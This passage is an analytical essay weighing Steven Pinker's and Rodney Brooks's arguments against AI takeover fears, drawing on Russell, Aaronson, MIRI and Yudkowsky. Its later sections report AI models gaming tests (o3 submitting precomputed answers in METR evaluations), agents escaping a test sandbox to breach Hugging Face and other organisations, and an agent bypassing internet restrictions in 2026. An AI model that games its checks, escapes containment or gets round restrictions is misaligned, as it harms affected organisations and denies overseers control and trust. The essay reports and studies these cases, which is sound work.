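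### Jets, shmoos and a spy comedy

Pinker calls the takeover story the "Robopocalypse", which is purely a jibe. He also calls Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking a bit hypocritical, since Musk's company makes self-driving cars and Hawking spoke through a computer. That is purely a jibe too, because people can use a technology and still be right about its dangers.

Pinker's best-known joke is that fearing a superintelligent machine makes as much sense as fearing that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. His point is that a machine can outdo an animal at something without acquiring the animal's appetites. That is true, but it contradicts none of the six premises. Pinker adds that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, blobby creatures in an American comic strip who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

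Another joke is about the television comedy *Get Smart*, in which a robot told to "Grab the waiter" lifts the man over its head and, when told to "Kill the light", shoots it. This one contains an objection to the idea of goal misspecification, because it implies that only a stupid machine would take an order so literally.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also quotes Pinker as finding it "telling" how few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. This is an outside-view argument about the men who tell the stories. The same article reports a jibe in return from an AI safety researcher, who begged someone to make Pinker read anything on the subject that wasn't a news story.

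### Intelligence without motives

Pinker's first serious argument is that people confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says that the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans can reason, but they also want to dominate rivals and hoard resources, because they evolved through the competition of natural selection. A machine that people design has no such history, so its intelligence would not make it seek conquest.

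This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks clever machines will automatically want to rule. But in treating goals as separate from intelligence, Pinker concedes the orthogonality thesis. He accepted it by name in a podcast debate with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He called it a "fancy-schmancy" way of restating David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason cannot choose our ultimate aims. On this point Pinker sides with Bostrom against Cegłowski and Chiang.

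Pinker did suggest how reason could lead to decency. Anyone who needs to persuade other people, he said, will have little success insisting that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". Chiang's argument from insight lacked a step like this. But Pinker's argument works only for those who depend on how others treat them, and the machine in both stories no longer does.

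The defenders also reply that a machine need not value power for its own sake to seek it, because of instrumental convergence. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, explained the distinction between final goals and the means to them at a panel in Brussels in October 2017. Häggström writes in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019) that Pinker repeated his argument minutes later as if nobody had answered it.

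### A contraption of gadgets

Pinker's second argument is that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", a collection of separate skills such as finding food, making friends and recognising faces. He rejects the idea that it is a single substance that people have more of than animals and a machine might have more of than people. Each skill needs its own knowledge, he argues, and a machine can gain that knowledge only by testing explanations against the world, one field at a time. If he is right, fast self-improvement and overpowering intelligence are both less likely.

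Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, admired Pinker's book and thought other dangers more urgent than AI. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he agreed that minds contain many special-purpose parts but thought they obviously also have some general ability to solve problems. He wrote that Newton had more of this ability than a fool, and that a fool has more than a chicken. He also doubted that Newton came near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and our ancestors' food supply had restricted the size of his brain.

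Russell replied to Pinker that the comparison does not require a single scale. Chimpanzees beat people at memorising strings of digits, yet nobody would choose to be the chimpanzee. He said engineers approach generality by removing restrictions one at a time. A Go program has access to the whole board and all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred moves. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle move each of them ten times a second, making nearly two trillion choices in ten years, with much of the world out of sight. Russell thought a machine that could handle all this was a long way off, but he saw no point at which the idea stopped making sense.

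Some of the disagreement may come from disputes within psychology over the g factor, the common element in people's scores on different mental tests. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggested to Pinker by email that these disputes had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence running from animals to machines. This could explain why people believe in the scale, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

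Pinker also wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought such a project would be commercially dubious and the concept "barely coherent". Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, a Salon article attacking the book, replied that there were at least 45, including one at Pinker's own university. So Pinker's statement was wrong when he made it. His commercial doubt has also proved wrong, since investors have put enormous sums into systems meant to do many kinds of work.

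His picture of the technology was more accurate at the time. The AI systems of 2018 were what he called idiot savants. One captioning program, for example, described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. In the 2020 debate he complained that if you asked an assistant such as Siri for restaurants that were not McDonald's, it would list the nearest McDonald's. He and Russell agreed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, would stall unless researchers combined it with older methods.

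Language models now handle such requests easily. A single trained network can also translate, write software and explain a contract, though it does some much better than others. Pinker was right that ability is uneven, but wrong to infer that each ability would need its own program. We can't infer from either fact how far one system could surpass people. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) recorded that the two were still arguing that July about what superintelligence would be. The blogger sympathised with Pinker, whose research on regular and irregular verbs had taught him to ask for a mechanism.

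### The chip factory

Pinker argues against fast self-improvement by quoting the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI. You instantly design a better microprocessor to run on, but then you have to manufacture it. The factory needs enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and rooms with airlocks and filters, and somebody has to build the power plants too. Naam concludes that the real world has got in the way of your "upward spiral".

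Naam's point makes it much harder to believe that a machine could redesign its own hardware over a weekend. It applies less to software, which a machine can change without building anything. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If a chip factory takes three years to build, better algorithms alone would let existing chips do 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much by the time it opens. But researchers achieved that rate with a growing supply of chips for their experiments, so Naam's point still partly applies to software.

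Pinker goes further and says that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Aaronson compared this to a mammoth judging the first humans harmless. The mammoth would have been right for a long time, because intelligent animals need time to develop spears. But over somewhere between ten thousand and a million years, humans became a catastrophe for wild animals. The comparison supports Pinker's doubts about a takeover within days, but it offers no reassurance about the long run. Human cooperation is also easy to get, since companies are already buying chips and building power plants for AI.

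Pinker's advice to anyone who imagines a malevolent, tamper-proof computer with power over everything is "Don't build one." Aaronson answered that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that code is much easier to copy than a bomb.

### Gifted and moronic, brilliant and imbecilic

Pinker's third argument, that the stories refute themselves, gives his critique its force. The genie stories, he writes, require humans so gifted that they can design an all-knowing and all-powerful AI, yet so "moronic" that they would give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI so brilliant that it can transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

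The first is about the gifted designers. Neither story requires an all-powerful machine, only one that people cannot stop, and neither requires makers who understand what they have made. In the takeover story, people build only the first version. Pinker himself says in the extract that the recent advances came from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of how intelligence works. In *Enlightenment Wars*, a reply to his critics a year after the book, he adds that people often cannot reconstruct how a neural network reached a decision. People can build something powerful without understanding it, and they are then more likely to give it a goal they never intended.

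The second claim is that these designers hand over control without testing. In the takeover story, the machine behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, so nobody hands it over. In the slower paperclip story, people do hand over control, but gradually, and each step could follow a successful trial. Both stories assume that the tests miss the problem, which is a serious assumption but does not require the designers to be moronic.

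Pinker describes the machine's brilliance fairly enough, except for the transmutation. In 2020 he added that human bodies are a poor source of iron for paperclips, and he is right. An adult contains about 4 grams, enough for perhaps four small clips. Eight billion people would yield about 32,000 tonnes, as much metal as the world's steelworks produce in about ten minutes. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have much better reasons to get rid of people, since they use steel for other things and might switch it off.

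Everything then depends on the fourth claim, that the machine misunderstands what people want.

### Understanding an order without being moved by it

The standard reply, which MIRI gave to Ernest Davis, is that a machine can understand what people want and still not act on it. Suppose an AI has to hold the water behind a dam at a set level after heavy rain. It has two options and predicts the results of each, including how the people who gave it the job would react. The figures are invented.

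| Option | Water level is off by | Chance that the operators object |
|---|---|---|
| Open every gate at once, flooding the town | 1 cm | 99% |
| Open the gates gradually | 40 cm | 1% |

If the machine picks the option with the smallest error in the water level, it floods the town. It correctly predicts that the operators will be horrified, so it has not misunderstood anybody, but the prediction has no effect on its choice. A cleverer machine might put the chance of an objection at 99.9 per cent, and it would still flood the town.

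Now suppose its builders add a penalty of 1,000 times the chance of an objection. The first option scores 1 + 990 = 991 and the second scores 40 + 10 = 50. The machine picks the lower total, so the town stays dry. Its understanding is the same as before, but now affects its choice.

Pinker's first argument supports this reply. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine could understand what people want without wanting to give it to them. Within weeks of the book's publication, Aaronson wrote that the self-refutation argument is "in fundamental tension" with Pinker's claims that intelligence is a set of tools and that tools come without motives. Such tools could serve a goal that looks insane to us, just as clever men have used their intelligence to satisfy their lust.

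Pinker has sometimes avoided the conflict by changing what "intelligent" means. In a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that a machine pursuing only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit I" (intelligent). In *Enlightenment Wars* he said that an AI that engineers cannot make respect our goals "won't be truly intelligent". Russell objected that Pinker was using the word to mean behaving as we would wish. By that definition no intelligent machine could be dangerous, but a machine that didn't meet it might still be able to flood the town. The definition also makes goals part of intelligence, though Pinker's first argument had separated the two.

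### Choosing among conflicting goals

Pinker has a better defence that doesn't depend on a definition. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it *is* intelligence". Real machines always serve several purposes. A car has to go fast, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a silencer and a catalytic converter. He told Coyne that even his food processor has a safety guard. A dam controller that ignored the town would therefore be a bad one, and no engineer would build it.

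This can be consistent with his first argument, because goals may come from outside intelligence even if the skill of balancing them is part of it. This is also a fair criticism of the popular stories, nearly all of which feature a machine with one crude aim.

Russell called the difference between one goal and many "a complete red herring". However many goals a machine has, they combine into a ranking of possible futures, from best to worst. The danger comes from what the ranking omits, and people are bound to omit something. Nobody's list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody has ever had to defend it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell added that a powerful optimiser will typically push whatever is missing from its list to extreme values, because this helps it do better on what the list includes.

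A small example shows why. A machine divides 100 units of money among output (*x*), the safety of workers (*y*) and the cleanness of a river (*z*). Its makers remember the first two and forget the river, so it maximises

√*x* + √*y*

The machine scores highest by spending 50 on output, 50 on safety and nothing on the river, because every unit spent on the river would lower the score. This balances its two conflicting goals perfectly, which is the skill Pinker describes. If the makers add √*z* to the score, the machine spends about 33 on each of the three. So intelligence can find the right balance among the goals a machine has, but it cannot supply a missing goal.

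The example depends on the river competing with the other two for money. A machine has less reason to disturb things that don't compete for what it needs, and one that optimises weakly may leave much else alone. Pinker similarly asked why anyone would build a general optimiser and let it use any means, when people could build tools for particular problems. He also noted that Russell's own arguments count against superintelligence. If the world is too complicated for engineers to predict how a machine might fail, it may also be too complicated for the machine to predict how people will respond to its plans.

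That is a good objection to a takeover that works flawlessly at the first attempt, but a weaker one to slow damage, which needs no brilliant plan. Russell borrowed an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who sees the fossil-fuel industry as a kind of algorithm that has maximised profit and outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker thought it simpler to say that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage they do. But damage that nobody pays for is left out of the calculation, just as the river is, so his explanation is much closer to Russell's than he made it sound.

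### Bridges that don't fall down

The other half of Pinker's defence is that engineers test what they build. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they "just call it 'building bridges'", and concludes that safe AI is simply AI.

He quoted the line again in the 2020 debate, and Russell did not dispute it, but they draw different lessons from it. Pinker uses it to describe how engineers already work. Russell thinks AI research still has to become the kind of engineering in which safety goes without saying. He told Pinker that the standard way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise, is "completely broken". He wants machines that take account of their uncertainty about what people want, and admits that this approach has unsolved problems of its own.

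In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker supported his confidence by pointing to the fall in death rates at work, at home and in transport. Western societies once put up with shocking rates, but these have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He wrote that people who fear AI imagine engineers will suddenly forget all this and hand the physical world to untested machines.

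This is some of the best evidence any of the five critics offers, because it describes what institutions have actually done. But Pinker says they did it by using "feedback from accident statistics". Engineers learned from accidents that killed some people but left others alive to improve the design. His evidence therefore counts strongly against the premise that there will be no adequate warning or correction, provided that the first serious AI failures are survivable, and Yudkowsky's main fear is that they won't be.

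Russell doubted that tests could give much assurance about a machine more capable than its testers. Tests can miss faults even in simple products, which can't try to fool the testers as such a machine might. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still sold it in the 1990s with a fault in division (not multiplication, as Russell said). Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one random division in nine billion, so a billion random tests would have had only about a one in ten chance of finding it.

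Russell also had an example of an objective that went wrong after release. Yann LeCun had told him on Facebook that people would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell mentioned click-through, which means choosing what to show people according to what they click on. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped using it years before, and when Russell asked why, LeCun answered that it was the incorrect objective. So some of the best engineers in the world had deployed an incorrect objective, which LeCun and Pinker thought only fools would do. But the company noticed and changed the objective, as Pinker would expect.

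Pinker and Russell agreed more in the debate than their examples suggest. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because people would probably get early warnings. But he thought people would act on them only if somebody had already described the possible failures.

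Russell and Pinker drew different lessons from the history of nuclear power. Russell said the nuclear industry neglected its risks, suffered Chernobyl, and so lost most of the benefits of nuclear power. Pinker said exaggerated fear of accidents did the damage, by keeping countries dependent on fossil fuels that kill far more people. Both claims can be true. Pinker also compared the fear of AI to a fear of toxic killer gerbils, whose probability is not quite zero either. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

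### The quarrel over quotations

Torres, who studies threats to human survival and was then writing as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of bad scholarship as well as bad arguments. The quotations that Torres called misused in the Salon article came from Eric Zencey and Kai Bird, and the bridge quotation was not among them. Zencey had written that there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". He told Torres that Pinker's use of the line was accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he did believe in an ecological crisis. Bird had written that certain grim facts should persuade any reasonable person that "humanity is screwed". He was writing specifically about nuclear weapons, and told Torres he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable.

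Pinker replied in his letter to Coyne that he had borrowed apt phrases without claiming that the writers agreed with him. This defence is fair for the Zencey quotation because, as Zencey had said, a thought can be seductive and also true. It is weaker for the Bird quotation, because Pinker used Bird's remark about one danger to illustrate fatalism about many. Neither quotation bears on AI.

The complaint about Russell is justified. Pinker had listed him among experts who publicly doubted that advanced AI threatens humanity, and Russell confirmed to Torres that this was incorrect. Pinker defended the listing by saying that the same article by Russell gave five reasons for optimism about managing the risk. But someone can be optimistic about managing a risk without doubting that it exists.

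Torres also challenged Pinker's outside-view argument, which compares the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs and almost nothing happened. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres points out that the news report Pinker cites also mentions a US Senate finding that the repairs had averted a crisis. Pinker's answer, given in the book, is that many countries and small firms made no preparations and had no trouble either. That suggests people overspent, but some of the repairs may still have been necessary. The date problem was also easier to prepare for than the dangers in the AI stories, because everyone knew exactly when the trouble would come and what would cause it.

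The rest of the exchange was mostly personal. Pinker wrote that his book posed an existential threat to Torres's career, and Torres repeated the label "AI denialism", which likens Pinker to people who reject climate science. Neither remark is evidence for or against any premise.

### The genie and the cheat

Language models test Pinker's claim that a capable machine would understand what people mean, and the claim has held up well on ordinary requests. A model that controls the lights in a house will take "kill the light" as a request to switch one off. Nobody had to program in the idiom, because the model learned it from an enormous amount of text. The literal-minded genie is a poor guide to these systems. That counts against Musk's strawberry picker and other versions in which someone gives a foolish order, but much less against Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions, in which the trouble starts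 with the design or the training.

Pinker's argument explains only part of this success. He said that reading a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, and the models' performance suggests that this ability does come with skill in language. But their makers also trained them to give answers that people rate as helpful, so what they understand about a request affects what they do, as in the second version of the dam controller.

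Developers train and test models in other ways too, often with a program that checks the result. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a check without doing the task it is meant to test. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and the checking program tries three lists. The model could write a function that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. The function would get full marks but couldn't sort any other list.

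METR reported in June 2025 that recent models were doing this. On a set of difficult research-engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts. In one case, asked to speed up a program, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and submitted that. On a larger set of more general tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. One likely reason is that it could see how the scoring worked on the research tasks.

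METR then asked o3 whether its solution matched what the user had intended. It said no ten times out of ten.

This is evidence against the claim that a capable system could go wrong only through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". When asked directly afterwards, o3 could tell that its solution was not what the user wanted. Its answers don't prove that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked, but they show that the failure was not simply an inability to understand them. The figures are for a model from early 2025, and later models may cheat more or less often.

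Cheating on a programming test is also far less serious than turning the world into paperclips. METR caught the cheating because it was testing the model, as Pinker said engineers would. By the time METR published the results, OpenAI had already released o3 to the public.

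## Rodney Brooks on magic and suddenness

Rodney Brooks is the kind of engineer Pinker trusts to test machines before giving them any power. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which sold robots to factories. His objection to the takeover story comes largely from that work. In his experience, new machines arrive late and spread slowly, so people have years to find their flaws.

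### A tool and not a threat

In November 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, Brooks wrote a post advising people who feared malevolent AI to "relax. Chill." Robohub, a robotics site, reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that a machine that set out to harm people would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands more skilful than ours and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought the Roomba had perhaps as much volition as any robot then in use, yet it could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

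Brooks thought faster computers alone would not supply what AI was missing. Winged aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that took new mathematics about stalling. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and that with spectacular luck the next thirty would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

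Some LessWrong readers largely agreed with Brooks. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one reader found him "a little glib" but accepted most of his statements and thought safety research was probably mostly premature.

MIRI published a fuller reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, in January 2015. Brooks had cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they wrote. He concluded that everybody was guessing, but he then made a confident prediction of his own. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, commented that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be too confident that it will come soon or that it will come late. MIRI added that a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would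 build a flying machine within sixty years, but no good reason to say it was centuries away.

Sotala and MIRI were right about this. MIRI also pointed out that even a long wait might not be long enough. If powerful AI is 200 years away and safe AI is 250 years away, people have to start on safety early.

MIRI also objected to the word "malevolent". In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes by making millions of trades its programmers had not intended. The software did this efficiently and without ill will towards anybody.

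### Paperclips, horses and factory wiring

Brooks (2017) returned to the subject in a long blog essay, "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version that omitted the essay's two passages on the paperclip maximizer.

In one of them he accepted that machines can pursue a badly chosen goal in a small way. For example, after someone buys an airline ticket, they keep seeing advertisements online for tickets to the same city. But he thought the paperclip maximizer could never exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. When a reader questioned this in the comments, Brooks replied that a machine that has to trick people out of their possessions must know what people want. The reader conceded the point but said that the machine still had no reason to care, and Brooks did not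 answer. Pinker made much the same argument a few months later, and the reader's reply counts against his argument too.

Brooks also called it a vain hope to prove mathematically that an AI shares our goals. Large teams working for years, he wrote, cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. But he noted that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than we are and have desires of their own, without "a single theorem about horses". People stayed in charge of horses because they could outthink them, however, and in the takeover story they cannot outthink the AI. His remark about hackers also gives a reason to worry about takeover, since it implies that nobody could prove a program would keep an AI contained.

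In the other passage he called the paperclip story a "nutty fantasy" because factories are hard to change. Most run on a type of controller introduced in 1968, which engineers still program as if it were a network of electrical relays. Consultants spend weeks finding out what is in a factory before tradespeople rewire it to change how it works. One large manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

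Brooks's argument is similar to Naam's point about the chip factory, but with evidence from existing plants. A machine trying to take over the world's factories within days would need a great many electricians to rewire them. This is a strong objection to a sudden paperclip takeover, but a weak one to the slower version, in which companies pay for the rewiring because it is profitable.

### Newton and the iPhone

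Four of Brooks's seven sins apply directly to the two stories. To illustrate one of them, "imagining magic", he imagines that a time machine brings Isaac Newton to the present and someone hands him an iPhone. It glows, plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not explain how it works, so he would have no idea of its limits. He might expect it to work forever, as prisms do, or to turn lead into gold.

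Brooks said that whenever he debated the dangers of AI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He wrote that this "is not an argument" because nobody knew how to build such a machine or whether it could exist. He called such claims faith-based because nobody can refute them when the machine's properties are unknown.

The complaint applies well to Yudkowsky's defence that a cleverer machine might find a better plan than his. Brooks is right that this gives a sceptic nothing to check. The complaint does less damage to MIRI's argument about speed, which at least includes a definite claim.

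Ignorance can also make people expect too little. On the blog, Brooks asked whether Newton would guess that he could use the phone to talk to people anywhere in the world, which he presumably wouldn't. In the magazine version, somebody demonstrates this to Newton, so all the remaining examples are of expecting too much. Brooks did quote Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

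One reader objected that people could use similar reasoning to dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there were data on warming, but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. Researchers had little to measure in 2017, but they can now test general-purpose systems, so both sides can argue from more than guesses about technology nobody has seen.

### Frisbees and iPods

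The next sin on Brooks's list is mistaking performance for competence. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that she also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Such assumptions about people are usually right. In 2017, programs could label such a photograph correctly but could not answer any of these questions. Anyone who judged them as we judge the stranger would have thought them far more capable than they were. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already warned that words such as "think" have many meanings, which makes it hard to say when a machine is thinking.

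Language models that accept pictures can now answer the Frisbee questions, so the example is out of date, but the warning is still useful. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, he asked how to make a compiler work on Apple's new chips. It gave him detailed instructions for using functions whose names looked just like Apple's own, but the functions turned out not to exist. A human programmer who wrote so fluently about Apple's software would probably have known whether the functions existed.

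The third sin is "exponentialism", the assumption that anything growing by steady multiples will keep doing so. When Brooks ran his laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much music an iPod costing about $400 could store.

| Year, in the magazine | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

He would then extrapolate that ten more annual doublings would take storage from 160 gigabytes to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes. Growth collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music collection, because customers had no use for more storage.

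The dates in this table slightly weaken Brooks's example. His blog dated the first iPod to 2003 and had storage doubling exactly every year. In the magazine's table, the same four doublings take five years, or fifteen months each. At that rate, ten more years would give only about 41,000 gigabytes. His point still holds, because that is 160 times too many.

Exponential growth can therefore stop suddenly, and Brooks doubted that AI had ever been growing that way. He described the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making. But the iPod stopped improving because customers had enough storage. It is hard to imagine companies ever having enough cheap intelligence, so growth in AI is more likely to stop for another reason, such as a shortage of chips or data.

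### Arrogant, annoying and grumpy

Brooks makes his best argument under the heading "Hollywood scenarios". Science-fiction films often take the world as it is and add one new thing. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a coin-operated payphone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a woman. The film-makers imagined a machine with human abilities but forgot that everything else would have changed too.

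Brooks thought that people who predict disaster from AI make the same mistake of imagining a superintelligence arriving in a world that has never met anything like it. He wrote that such machines would evolve over time, among many other intelligent machines, and that people would already have plenty of experience with them. Arrogant, unpleasant machines would come first, then quite annoying ones, then really grumpy ones, and then somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent versions of the machines people fear, all long before any machine wanted to get rid of us. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. He accepted that there might be challenges but said they would not be sudden, and that scenarios that depend on shock "will never be right, or even close".

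The passage is funny, but it is also a serious objection to fast self-improvement and to the premise that people get no adequate warning or correction. Brooks's argument requires both that warnings will come and that people will heed them. If warnings are 90 per cent likely, and people who receive them have a 60 per cent chance of putting things right in time, the chance of being saved this way is 54 per cent.

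Bostrom's four phases directly answer the claim about warnings, since his machine behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Developers who correct every machine that behaves rudely may end up with safe machines or merely polite ones. MIRI's example of Knight Capital suggests another difficulty, which is that Brooks arranged his machines by temper, while the machine in the stories has none. The early warnings might come from a system that is working hard at the wrong thing, as when o3 cheated on its programming tests, and people waiting for a grumpy machine could overlook them.

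### Smoke under the door

The best-known argument that people will not heed warnings is in Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which appeared a few weeks after Brooks's essay. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

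In Yudkowsky's explanation, nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking whether the others are worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce warning signs but never a clear alarm, because people can always dispute what a new advance means. Experts don't reliably foresee major advances either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, one of them suggested a score of 80 or 90 per cent on a set of common-sense language puzzles,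 on which the best result was then 50 or 60. Within months, researchers had reached about 70.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his fear that people would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

Yudkowsky's main subject was whether people would agree that human-level AI was close. Brooks was writing about machines that misbehave, and an actual misdeed, such as a burglary, is harder to explain away than a forecast. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay also made the good point that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. If so, people could prepare to act on a signal before everyone agrees on what it means.

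### Has progress been gradual?

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. A correction two months after publication lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly affects the trend.

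The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test scores, has also risen without a sudden leap. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Progress sped up by about 90 per cent in spring 2024 and has since been fairly steady, at around 15 points a year.

So far, Brooks is right that capable machines come after slightly less capable ones, but the changes he expected to take decades have taken months. If task length doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a model that can manage 16 hours of work will have a successor a year later that can manage 128, about three working weeks. Brooks's iPod example is a reason not to extend the trend much further, because ten years at that rate would give tasks of about two million years. But even if the trend ends long before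 then, it could still have gone far enough to matter.

Smooth progress in ability can also lead to a sudden change in outcomes. A horse whose best jump improves by five centimetres a year stays behind a 1.5-metre fence for years, and then one spring it clears the fence and gets out. An owner who measures the jumps can see this coming. Measuring AI systems can give similar warning, but METR said in May 2026 that its tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours, and it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that.

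### Have people heeded the warnings?

Several warnings came from AI laboratories' own agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so they were neither grumpy nor belligerent. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

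The companies did respond. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described pausing some of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for October because it had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

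The American government's response was weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the same day, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that Trump did not intend to hold the industry back.

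Both Brooks and Yudkowsky can find support in these incidents. Warnings came while people could still act on them, and companies gave up time and a product launch to do so, as Brooks would expect. But the agent got past its restriction only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the first round of corrections was not enough. People also disagreed about what the incidents meant, which makes them look much more like ambiguous signs of danger than a clear warning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace and Sam Altman agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

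The argument has continued since. In the first week of October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). That same week, New York's city council questioned people from the labs about the risks.

None of these incidents threatened humanity, and people discovered all of them afterwards. They cannot show what would happen if the first really dangerous system also hid what it was doing.

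### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has tested his own forecasts more openly than most people who write about AI. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic.

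His earlier remarks can be marked too.

| Statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
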